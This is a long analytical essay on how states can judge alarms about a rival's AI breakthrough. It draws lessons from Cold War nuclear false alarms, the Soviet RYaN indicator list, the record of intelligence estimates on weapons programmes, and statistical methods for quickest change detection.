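| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers soon disbelieved the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screens never showed the false missiles because their data came by another route. This helped NORAD reject the warning, but its officers could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else.

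The officers still took half an hour to end the alarm. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon's duty officer called the more senior threat assessment conference to settle the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already said there was no attack. The conference also led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, although nobody had found new evidence of missiles.

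The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, even though its officers knew about the earlier fault. The telephone conference ended four minutes after the first false display, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

Investigators never fully explained the false alarms. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again. Podvig points out that random 2s in the missile counts do not account for the 9,000 missiles that one screen showed on 28 May, or the six that another showed on 6 June. GAO, the government's auditor, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers to the task in *NORAD's Missile Warning System*.

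In a memorandum of 13 June, the Department of Defense explained that bombers had to go on higher alert after any missile warning, "however unlikely". This pre-planned response was tolerable because crews could switch the engines off again, and because bombers that waited for certainty might not survive a real attack. Brown also told Carter, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that he worried repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

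### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow. A Soviet satellite had apparently detected a missile launch from the United States, and the warning system soon reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, had to judge whether the warning was real.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that the satellite had detected sunlight. It watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally helped the atmosphere absorb reflected light. That night the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were in line. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight that looked like hot missile exhaust to the infrared sensor. The researchers inferred this from the geometry, but the Soviet Union seems to have accepted a similar explanation.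 The next year it began using a second satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one would always have a view without such reflections.

Petrov reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He also had reason to distrust the satellites, which had entered full service only that year. He judged the alarm false, but could not be sure until any missiles would have come within range of the ground radars. By his later account, he waited 23 minutes.

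Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it assumed that an American first strike would be a mass attack. Soviet leaders at the time feared a "decapitation" strike, in which a few fast missiles would kill them before they could respond. An officer with that fear in mind might have found five missiles more convincing. The same reasoning would also have failed in the American false alarm of 1979, when the screens showed a mass attack.

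Accounts differ about what Petrov did. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and that Soviet procedure would have been to retaliate. Podvig thinks Petrov did report the alarm and insisted it was false. Forden and colleagues suggest that the computer may have sent the warning to the General Staff automatically, since officers there seem to have telephoned Petrov to ask about it.

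Podvig also doubts that Petrov's decision alone would have settled the outcome. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the warning, and he is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory. He argues that the leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. His argument from procedure is strong, but nobody can know how frightened leaders would have acted if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Podvig still thinks it took courage to contradict the computer. Petrov later came under investigation, and he believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment.

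### The Norwegian rocket

False alarms continued after relations improved. On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It resembled a missile from an American submarine. Analysts have suggested that the Russians took a single missile seriously because one high-altitude nuclear explosion could blind their radars before a larger attack. Petrov's rule that a real attack would begin with many missiles did not account for this possibility.

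Scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the flight weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crew. The crew's warning went up the chain of command and activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, which he would have used to communicate with his commanders about a launch. Within minutes the radar data showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

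Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to deciding to fire, and a show of readiness may have suited him while his army was doing badly in Chechnya. The failure to pass on Norway's notice is better established. A state that warned its rival about a large AI training run would face the same problem if the notice went to a foreign ministry and never reached the analysts watching the data centre.

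### A list of 292 signs

RYaN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet intelligence effort to learn in advance if the West had decided to strike first. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, introduced it in 1981. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) include his instruction "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". Under this order, an officer who missed real preparations would have failed at the main task, but Andropov did not mention the opposite error of reporting preparations that did not exist.

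In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London office 20 tasks. Officers were to find out how much blood the British had in store, where leaders would go in a war, and what senior people in the churches and banks were doing. By the mid-1980s the list had grown to 292 indicators, covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. One concerned the treatment of important documents at the US National Archives, and others activity around government buildings in Washington, including the White House car park. According to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, the East German intelligence service reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the indicators to some degree.

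Some of the indicators were sensible. Nate Jones, one of the three, thinks the full catalogue looks more rational than earlier accounts suggested, and notes that the watchers had identified the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, is less impressed, because some of the signs, such as stockpiled oil and the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war. He suspects the planners were still thinking of Germany's invasion in 1941.

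A long list of indicators produces alarms in peacetime unless analysts know how often each one normally occurs. If each of the 292 indicators had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, Moscow would have seen about 15 a month. A large military exercise might have added 30 more at once, through troop flights, new radio procedures and commanders moving to bunkers, and an analyst who treated these as independent signs of war would have counted one exercise 30 times.

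Fischer found no sign that the KGB or the East Germans had ranked or weighted the indicators, or properly dealt with the danger of false positives. He also could not tell how many indicators would have amounted to a prediction of attack. According to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, a 1990 report to the US president describes a KGB computer model with "over 40,000 weighted elements". The two accounts may describe different parts of the effort. Even if the KGB used weights, it had no past nuclear attacks to test them against.

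Some of the people in charge understood the difficulty. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), by East German foreign intelligence chief Markus Wolf, describes how KGB general Lev Shapkin discussed it with East German officers in August 1984. Shapkin pointed out that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might come without most of the signs on the list. He wanted the list to include only steps that an attacker would have to take.

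If a state must take a certain step before it can attack, the absence of that step rules out an attack. Its presence may mean very little, since the state could take the same step as part of an exercise. Similarly, if an AI breakthrough requires a very large cluster of chips, the absence of such a cluster rules out the breakthrough, but its presence may mean very little.

Shapkin most wanted documents from inside Western governments that recorded the decision itself. The list was for use when no such documents were available, and the East Germans admitted in a 1986 report that agents had not yet reached the places where such a decision would be made. The agents did reach NATO headquarters, where they obtained details of the alliance's crisis procedures, which were designed to give warning of a Soviet attack. The KGB and the East Germans argued that NATO could also use the procedures to prepare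 its own attack, so even good inside information did not reassure them.

### Pressure to report

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described RYaN as a "vicious circle". Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. A report that an officer would send whether or not an attack was coming has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate of the chance of an attack.

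Other evidence suggests that the reports were often dull. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, dismissed the programme as a kind of window dressing that regularly reported that no country intended to bomb the Soviet Union in the next few days. The two accounts could each be true of different years. The surviving monthly reports date from 1986 to 1989, after the worst tension had passed, and no report from November 1983 is available.

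Wolf and his officers thought the exercise was a burdensome waste of time, but they kept expanding it. An official who privately doubts an alarm does little to correct it if the reports sent to Moscow leave out his doubts.

### How close 1983 came to war

In November 1983 NATO commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It ended a much larger series, Autumn Forge, which by Soviet estimates involved about 300,000 people. NATO had held such exercises before, but the National Security Archive (2013) lists several new elements, including an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence. Several of these matched items that later appeared in the RYaN catalogue. In February the KGB had told its officers that an attack would probably be disguised as manoeuvres, so activity that looked like an exercise was itself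 suspicious.

There is good evidence that the Soviet Union reacted. Viktor Yesin, who worked at the headquarters of the missile forces, recalled that his and other nuclear units went on "combat alert" and that the head of the General Staff was in a protected command post. British and American intelligence reported that Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them. Days after the exercise, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in Pravda that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell apart from preparations for an attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

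The historian Simon Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he argues that the Soviet bloc observed Able Archer calmly and that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. RYaN's timeline gives his argument some support. In October 1983 a KGB leader told Wolf that only some officers abroad had RYaN assignments. The KGB did not create its central RYaN division until July 1984, and the East Germans did not begin systematic collection until 1985. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior Soviet commander, later said that he did not remember Able Archer and had felt no immediate threat of war.

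Yesin said that his forces knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not completely exclude an attack, and that they never came close to launching. In 1981, Andropov, who was leading the Soviet Union by 1983, told the East Germans that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He added, "Maybe I am wrong." The National Security Archive, which takes the scare seriously, agrees that there is no evidence a Soviet launch was imminent.

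Most likely, Soviet leaders feared an American attack in general and some forces took precautions, but the leaders did not believe an attack had begun. RYaN is therefore poor evidence that a list of indicators can bring two states to the edge of war, but much better evidence of how such a list grows. Whichever side is right about 1983, the documents show that the list had a vague purpose and no test for false positives.

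### What stopped the errors

Independent sensors did the most to end the American alarms. Suppose a satellite system and a radar network would each detect 99% of mass attacks, with independent errors. If both show nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 10,000. Evidence about AI is far weaker. If two independent sources would each detect only 40% of breakthroughs and neither reports one, the odds of a breakthrough fall by a factor of less than three.

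The officers could also tell when a reported attack was implausible, because both sides had spent decades working out what a nuclear attack would look like. Missiles that had "already landed" without an explosion were easy to dismiss, and Petrov noticed that five missiles were too few for a real attack. But nobody has seen AI take over a laboratory's research, so an analyst has little basis for calling a report of it implausible.

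The staff at the warning posts were free to say they doubted the machine, and the senators concluded that human judgement had prevented any irrevocable step. Podvig is less confident about this safeguard. The officers in June 1980 had data showing no attack, yet they kept working through their checklists. He asks what would have happened if the false numbers had come from a sophisticated AI program instead of a simple counter. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the program had reached its assessment.

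Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who would respond to it. An intelligence service responsible for both assessing a rival's AI and sabotaging it would lack that separation.

Political calm helped too. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have escalated further if they had coincided with a crisis or with Soviet missile tests. Officers might then have launched the bombers. But calm was not always essential, since Petrov dismissed his alarm when relations were very bad, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. The comparison also suffers from survivorship bias, because historians can study these alarms only because none of them led to a nuclear war.

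### Why an AI alarm is harder to end

A missile alarm can be confirmed or ruled out within about half an hour, the time a missile takes to arrive from the other side of the world. A missile from a nearby submarine takes less. If nothing lands, everyone can agree that the alarm was false, and the crew can learn from it. Forden and colleagues note that by 2000 the Russians had more than 15 years of data on natural events that could set off false alarms from their satellites.

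An alarm about AI may never be followed by such a moment. If a rival laboratory releases nothing remarkable for six months, it may have had no breakthrough, or it may be keeping one secret. Each month without such a release is still some evidence against a breakthrough. In the earlier example, an alarm raises the probability of a breakthrough from 2% to 27%. Suppose a real breakthrough would then have a fixed chance each month of becoming unmistakable, for instance through a model far better than any rival's.

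| Chance that a real breakthrough reveals itself in a given month | Right after the alarm | After six quiet months | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 9% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

The first row might describe a company that sells its best models to the public, and the second a secret state project. A year after a false alarm, the probability would have fallen most of the way back to the original 2% for the company, but would still be far above it for the state project.

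Analysts would usually have more time to check an AI alarm than the officers at NORAD had. Even a fast breakthrough would probably take days or weeks to give its owner a decisive advantage, and in many forecasts it would take months. In that time a government could question a source, look for a second one and ask outside experts, none of which was possible in six minutes. It could also ask the rival, although Brezhnev's exchange with Carter is a discouraging precedent.

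People with more time to assess a threat may not use it to look for reasons to doubt the threat. RYaN ran for about eight years. In April 1989, KGB officers were still compiling monthly reports on signs of a surprise attack, even though no attack had come and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy whole classes of nuclear missiles.

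## The record of judging secret weapons programmes

A missile warning proves true or false within half an hour, but intelligence analysts may argue for ten years about whether another country is building a nuclear bomb. They study construction sites, import records and the careers of physicists, much as analysts of AI study data centres, chip sales and the careers of programmers. Scholars believe that about 25 states have tried to develop nuclear weapons. For many of them, historians can now compare what foreign governments believed with what was happening.

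### How close the comparison is

A nuclear programme resembles an AI project more than a missile launch does. It is slow and technical, and a state can hide it inside legitimate work, because a reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium for a bomb. An analyst who has correctly identified the reactor still has to judge what its owner wants, a difficulty that people watching for missiles rarely have.

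The comparison with AI also has weaknesses. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large plant. AI has no equivalent, since a laboratory could make a breakthrough on chips it already uses for other work. Since 1945 analysts have also known what a successful bomb programme looks like, and a test explosion has often settled whether a country had a bomb. Most programmes took so many years that a warning could arrive a year late and still be useful.

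For these reasons, an analyst of AI would probably do worse than the nuclear record suggests. However, AI companies are more open than weapons laboratories, which should make their ordinary progress easier to follow.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, spent several years in government archives comparing how American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, he calculated that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the continental European services were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He considers the exaggerated American estimates of Iraq before the 2003 war a major exception, and thinks people underrate intelligence services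 because inquiries and journalists concentrate on failures.

Montgomery and Mount's *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that became a journal article in 2014, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It examines American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states and finds that the United States overestimated their programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine article about Montgomery's research, reports that he later put the number of overestimates at nine. He thought the main cause was that analysts' conclusions followed government policy. Warnings about North Korea, for example, became more ominous in the early 2000s as Washington's policy hardened.

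Much of the disagreement arises because Bollfrass counted estimates while Montgomery and Mount counted countries. Suppose a service correctly reports 19 times that one country has no bomb programme, and once exaggerates the progress of another. It is right 95% of the time by the first method and half the time by the second. Montgomery and Mount also chose only states suspected of having tried to build a bomb, so American analysts got no credit for correctly judging that Norway was not trying. The same choice excludes any false alarm about a country that had no programme.

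The studies also cover different periods. Bollfrass studied the Cold War, whereas Montgomery and Mount studied cases from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s.

Later evidence can also undermine a scholar's verdict on an estimate. In 2010 Montgomery doubted that North Korea had the uranium enrichment programme American analysts had described. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges, which its officials said numbered 2,000. The visit didn't prove that the analysts had been right in 2002, but it greatly weakened the case for calling their judgement an overestimate. CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* points out that many other judgements can never be scored, because the facts needed to check them are not available.

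### When the alarms were wrong

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), the political scientist Nicholas Miller scored nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons. He converted each assessment into odds and counted it as correct if analysts gave better than even odds to something that happened in the period they were judging, usually ten years, or worse than even odds to something that didn't. This scoring makes it possible to separate false alarms from misses. Miller left out about a fifth of all assessments because words like "might" made them too vague to score.

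Nearly 80% of the rest were correct overall, but accuracy changed sharply. The counts below are calculated from percentages in his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a country would seek the bomb | 32 | 51 |
| Of these, wrong (false alarms) | 18 | 8 |
| Predictions that a country would not | 11 | 105 |
| Of these, wrong (misses) | 4 | 13 |
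| Share of all predictions that were right | 49% | 87% |
| Share of alarms that were false | 56% | 16% |

In the late 1950s false alarms far outnumbered misses, but in the 1960s misses were somewhat more common. This helps to reconcile the other two studies, since Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio covers a period starting in the 1960s, just after American analysts had been at their most alarmist. Miller's ratio for the 1960s is much smaller, at 13 to 8, perhaps because he scored judgements about what countries wanted but not about what they could build.

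In the 1950s, analysts wrongly judged that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany wanted the bomb, and they made this mistake at least twice for each country. All seven had advanced industry, and the analysts seem to have given too much weight to what these countries were able to do. An analyst who infers a secret AI project from a large stock of chips makes a similar mistake.

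Miller thinks the analysts improved by learning from their early failures. Better satellites seem a weaker explanation, because the new Corona satellites concentrated on other countries' nuclear sites and photographs reveal little about intentions. Analysts of AI have hardly any failed predictions of breakthroughs to learn from, so their first alarms may be closer in quality to those of 1957 than to those of 1966.

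### How 90% accuracy can hide bad alarms

Miller's numbers also give a rough likelihood ratio, whereas the earlier examples used invented ones. In 1960–66 the analysts predicted 43 of the 56 real cases (77%) and raised a false alarm in eight of the 100 others. An alarm was therefore about 9.6 times as likely when a country was seeking the bomb as when it was not. In 1957–58 they predicted 14 of 18 real cases but raised false alarms in 18 of the other 25. The ratio for those years is 1.08, so an American alarm carried almost no information.

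These are not strictly likelihood ratios, because an analyst's final judgement already includes a prior and Miller counts several judgements about the same country. But if experienced analysts achieved a ratio of only about 10 on a familiar subject, the 18 used in the earlier examples is probably too high for AI. With a 2% prior, a ratio of 9.6 gives an alarm a 16% chance of being right, below the 20% threshold used earlier.

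More than a third of the cases Miller scored turned out to be real, which made each alarm more credible. If the analysts of the 1960s had judged 1,000 cases with the same skill, and only 20 had been real, they would have caught 15, missed five and raised 78 false alarms. Although 84% of their alarms would have been false, their overall accuracy would have been 92%, compared with 98% for a service that answered "no bomb" every time.

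A minister therefore can't use Bollfrass's figure of over 90% to judge how far to trust an alarm. If a tenth of all estimates were wrong, and ten in every eleven errors were underestimates, then slightly under 1% of estimates were overestimates. Those overestimates would make up less than 5% of alarms if a fifth of all estimates were alarming, but nearly half if only one in 50 was. Bollfrass's article doesn't give the number of alarms. An overestimate also isn't always a false alarm, because analysts may have detected a real programme but thought it was two years further along than it was.

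None of these studies covers Chinese intelligence, so they don't show whether its analysts would do as well as the British or as badly as the East Germans.

### The German bomb

The German case is in one way the closest to AI, because nobody knew whether an atomic bomb would work. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe warned Washington the next year that Germany might turn it into a weapon. This fear drove the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb first. It also led to attacks on the Vemork plant in Norway, which made heavy water for German reactor research. Norwegian commandos wrecked the heavy-water equipment in February 1943, and American bombers attacked the plant that November.

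Germany had a small nuclear programme, but in 1942 the German army decided that it would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war. The Americans did not know this. They sent a mission of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, behind the advancing Allied armies to find out. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The following April the mission found an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which the Americans had achieved in December 1942.

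According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton calls the intelligence effort on Germany's atomic bomb programme "immensely successful" and credits its concentration under one man, General Leslie Groves, who also ran the Manhattan Project. The effort reached the right answer, but only when troops could seize documents and laboratories, five years after the first warnings. By then the Manhattan Project no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but almost everyone else carried on.

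The Americans then underestimated the Soviet Union. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, their intelligence agencies thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, Groves predicted that it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Reputation may partly explain why the Americans overestimated Germany and underestimated the Soviet Union, since Germany had some of the world's best physicists and many Americans considered the Soviet Union backward. Langan Riekhof and Lin trace the shock of DeepSeek to a similar assumption, that China could not produce competitive AI at scale.

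### Dimona

Even a good intelligence service can recognise a secret weapons programme years late. The United States recognised Israel's secret reactor near the desert town of Dimona for what it was only in the last months of 1960. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, also by Bollfrass, quotes historians who say that Israel had by then been committed to a nuclear programme for more than five years and had been digging at the site for at least two. An official American post-mortem in January 1961 recommended collecting more intelligence on such programmes, sharing it better and reporting more fully on countries' motives.

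Other services did worse. In 1985 West German intelligence was still looking for proof that Israel had nuclear weapons. In 1988 East German military intelligence announced that Israel had exactly 20 warheads, while the Stasi, the country's secret police, remained unsure.

Historians Avner Cohen and William Burr argue that if the Americans had found Dimona a year or two earlier, they could have pressed France and Norway to stop supplying it, and the project might not have survived. That is plausible, because a half-built reactor depends more on foreign suppliers than a finished one does. CIA's *Improving Role of Intel* adds that once the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea were fully under way, policymakers concluded, rightly or wrongly, that they had no strong means of blocking them. By finding Dimona late, the United States lost a chance to apply diplomatic pressure, but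 it did not suffer the lasting subordination that Arnold fears from a missed AI breakthrough.

### Two alarms in August 1998

On 17 August 1998 the New York Times reported that American spy satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountain, and that analysts believed North Korea meant to build a reactor there. The United States later inspected the site. Three days after the report, American cruise missiles destroyed al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials linked to nerve gas.

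NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* gives three reasons why the North Korean site, at Kumchang-ri, looked nuclear. The military construction crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon was working there. The heaps of soil implied a cavern big enough for a reactor, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have supplied cooling water. That October a South Korean opposition politician claimed that North Korea would soon be able to make eight to ten bombs a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni*.

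Kenneth Quinones, who had handled North Korea at the State Department and made 13 trips there, urged caution in *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998). He wrote that North Korea had put many factories and most military installations underground because it remembered American bombing in the Korean War. He suspected that officials who opposed diplomacy had leaked the story, and he proposed that Americans go and look.

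North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. It agreed to one in March 1999 and later received 600,000 tons of food worth about that much. In May a team of 14 spent two days underground, measuring and filming. *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (Rubin, 1999) reported that the team found almost nothing but bare rock, and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. American experts concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor, though North Korea could have adapted them with substantial work. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (Reeker, 2000) reported that a second team found the site unchanged a year later.

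The inspection found one tunnel empty but could not rule out nuclear work elsewhere in North Korea. Koch reports that Pakistan appeared to have passed centrifuge technology to North Korea in the late 1990s, at about the time the Americans were negotiating to enter the tunnel.

The United States decided to strike al-Shifa less than two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August, while officials feared more attacks. The main evidence against the factory was a soil sample taken beside it, in which American tests had found EMPTA, a chemical used near the end of making the nerve agent VX. According to The New York Review of Books, the CIA thought only VX production could explain so much EMPTA.

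President Clinton later asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target. *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target* (Clarke and McCarthy, 2000), a reply drafted by two of his officials, defended the strike but acknowledged the "somewhat inferential nature of our suspicions". Analysts had believed that the factory belonged to the state corporation in charge of Sudan's chemical weapons, and that Osama bin Laden had helped to fund that corporation. But they had inferred the factory's tie to the corporation partly from the soil sample, so the sample was counted twice, as evidence of nerve gas and of who controlled the factory. The government also didn't know that a businessman, Salah Idris, had bought the factory.

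Idris hired European laboratories to test the ruins, and they found neither EMPTA nor the longer-lasting chemical it breaks down into, according to *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999). Idris had an obvious interest in that result. However, less than 2% of EMPTA added to Sudanese soil remained after five days, and the Americans reportedly tested their sample a month after collecting it, so either the soil must have held a great deal of EMPTA or someone must have preserved the sample unusually well. A former employee of bin Laden's testified that al-Qaeda had been involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum, which supports the general suspicion but not the choice of this factory. There is persuasive evidence that al-Shifa made medicines, but whether it also made anything else is still disputed.

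### Why one was inspected and the other bombed

The quality of the evidence doesn't explain why Washington attacked Sudan's factory but not North Korea's site. An ingredient of nerve gas is more specific evidence of a weapons programme than an excavation in a mountain. If evidence had decided the matter, Washington would have had slightly more reason to attack North Korea's site after a positive soil test than Sudan's factory without one.

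The time available mattered more. Even the South Korean politician thought Kumchang-ri would need four to six years to start operating, so waiting nine months carried little risk. In Sudan's case, the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, wrote that failing to act on what the government knew would have been "the height of irresponsibility", in an article that The Washington Times (2005) reprinted. A government reasons this way when it considers missing a real threat very harmful.

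North Korea was also much more likely to retaliate than Sudan. It could have shelled Seoul, while Sudan had no comparable way to hit back. In the terms used earlier, W was large for Kumchang-ri and small for al-Shifa.

The United States also had better access to North Korea than to Sudan. North Korea had frozen its known plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement, so American diplomats had a reason to ask about Kumchang-ri and something to offer in return. American diplomats had left Sudan in early 1996. Within weeks, the CIA withdrew more than 100 reports of threats to Americans there because it decided their source had invented them, according to a speech in Congress reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

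The leak about Kumchang-ri, whatever its motive, exposed the claim to months of public argument, whereas planning for the al-Shifa strike was secret. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb first, ask questions later* reports that sceptics in the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department had little influence, and that nobody consulted people who knew about chemical manufacturing or Khartoum. The Future of Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group critical of the strike, says that American officials and foreign diplomats had visited the factory in the preceding months. If so, the planners might have learned a good deal by asking those visitors.

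An alarm about AI between the United States and China would combine features of both cases. Each country could retaliate, as North Korea could, but leaders might feel they had only weeks to act, as they did over Sudan. No agreement lets either country ask to see the other's laboratories. An attack would destroy much of the evidence, as the one in Khartoum did. Sabotage that wiped a data centre's records could leave both governments arguing for decades about what had been on its computers.

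### Size, imports and inspections

Bollfrass found that intelligence services judged larger and more complex programmes less accurately, and were more likely to misjudge countries that also produced nuclear energy. Collecting more information did not seem to make up for these difficulties. On this evidence, AI should be among the hardest subjects for an intelligence service to judge, because the industry is huge and nearly all of its equipment has civilian uses.

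Miller's data weakly suggest the opposite. After he allowed for other differences between countries, American assessments were about 10 percentage points more likely to be right for countries that had a nuclear power reactor, finished or under construction. That difference could easily be chance, and few countries had such reactors before 1966. Bollfrass's finding deserves more weight because he covers a longer period and more intelligence services, but it isn't settled.

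Programmes that relied heavily on imports were also harder to judge, which surprised Bollfrass because foreign purchases ought to leave a trail. British and American intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buy nuclear equipment abroad and still underestimated Pakistan's progress, possibly because a country that buys a component can skip the years of domestic work that analysts expect to see. A state that stole a finished AI model would skip almost all of the development work.

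Imports can also lead analysts to overestimate a weapons programme. Montgomery found that secret foreign help was often of poor quality, and that Libya and Iraq received a lot of it but still failed, so an analyst who counted their purchases would have been too alarmed. Smuggled AI chips are less likely to be of poor quality, since they arrive finished and work the same anywhere, but a buyer still needs people who can make thousands of them work together.

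Size and imports tended to go with worse intelligence estimates, but stricter inspection rules from the International Atomic Energy Agency tended to go with better ones, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of openly declared sites. This may be partly selection, because a government with nothing to hide has less reason to refuse strict rules. Bollfrass's explanation is that the inspectors' presence makes secret work much harder to conceal. Counting chips at declared data centres could similarly help detect a hidden cluster, but it would do little to detect a new algorithm running at a declared centre.

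He also found that formal commitments helped analysts. The restrictions a government refused to accept suggested which options it wanted to keep, even though analysts did not simply believe its promise to do without the bomb. Washington and Beijing could study each other's refusals in their new talks on AI, but a government might reject limits on AI research simply to protect its companies' profits.

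## The cost of waiting and the choice of a trigger

In the earlier examples, a state received one report and made one decision. In practice, new evidence arrives every month, and each time the state can act or keep watching. Watching longer improves the evidence, but a real breakthrough may become impossible to stop in the meantime.

### Quickest detection

Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. The standard method comes from factories, where an inspector wants to notice quickly that a machine has slipped out of adjustment, without stopping it for every odd part. The inspector keeps a running total, adding the logarithm of each new observation's likelihood ratio. The total rises with evidence of a change and falls with evidence against one. The inspector never lets it fall below zero, so that a long record of good performance doesn't delay the alarm if the machine later slips.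 When the total passes a chosen level, h, the inspector raises the alarm.

An intelligence service could keep the same kind of total. A month's evidence three times as likely with a breakthrough as without one would add about 1.1, and evidence a third as likely would subtract the same amount.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays the true ones. The mathematician Gary Lorden put this trade-off into exact form in 1971. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, he fixed a minimum for the average time to a false alarm and then looked for the rule with the shortest delay, judged by the worst moment at which the change could come. The running total turns out to be the best possible rule by that standard, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes. Its performance is roughly:

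average time between false alarms ≈ e^h

average detection delay ≈ h/D

D is the average amount that a month's evidence adds to the total once a breakthrough has happened. The second formula follows the intuition in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) that the alarm requires h units of evidence, which arrive at a rate of D a month.

Suppose D is 0.5. If the state will accept one false alarm per century, h has to be about 7.1, and the average delay is about 14 months. If it will accept one per decade, the average delay falls to about 10 months. To detect a breakthrough within three months on average, the state must set h at 1.5, and it will then have a false alarm every four or five months.

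These figures are rough, especially at low values of h. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives e^h only as a lower limit on the average time to a false alarm and describes the exact relation as too hard to compute directly. A closer approximation exists for one simple case, in which the monthly readings follow a bell curve and a breakthrough shifts the curve by one standard deviation, so that D is exactly 0.5.

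| Average time between false alarms | Delay, Lorden's approximation | Delay, bell-curve case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 14 months | 11 months |
| 10 years | 10 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4.5 months | 3 months | Under 2 months |

In the bell-curve case, a three-month delay means a false alarm about every 15 months. That is better than one every four or five months, but no government could attack a nuclear power every 15 months.

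By Lorden's approximation, each tenfold reduction in the rate of false alarms adds 4.6 months to the detection delay. That is acceptable if a breakthrough takes years to change the balance of power, but not if it takes only a few months. Better evidence avoids this tradeoff, since doubling D halves the delay at any given false-alarm rate.

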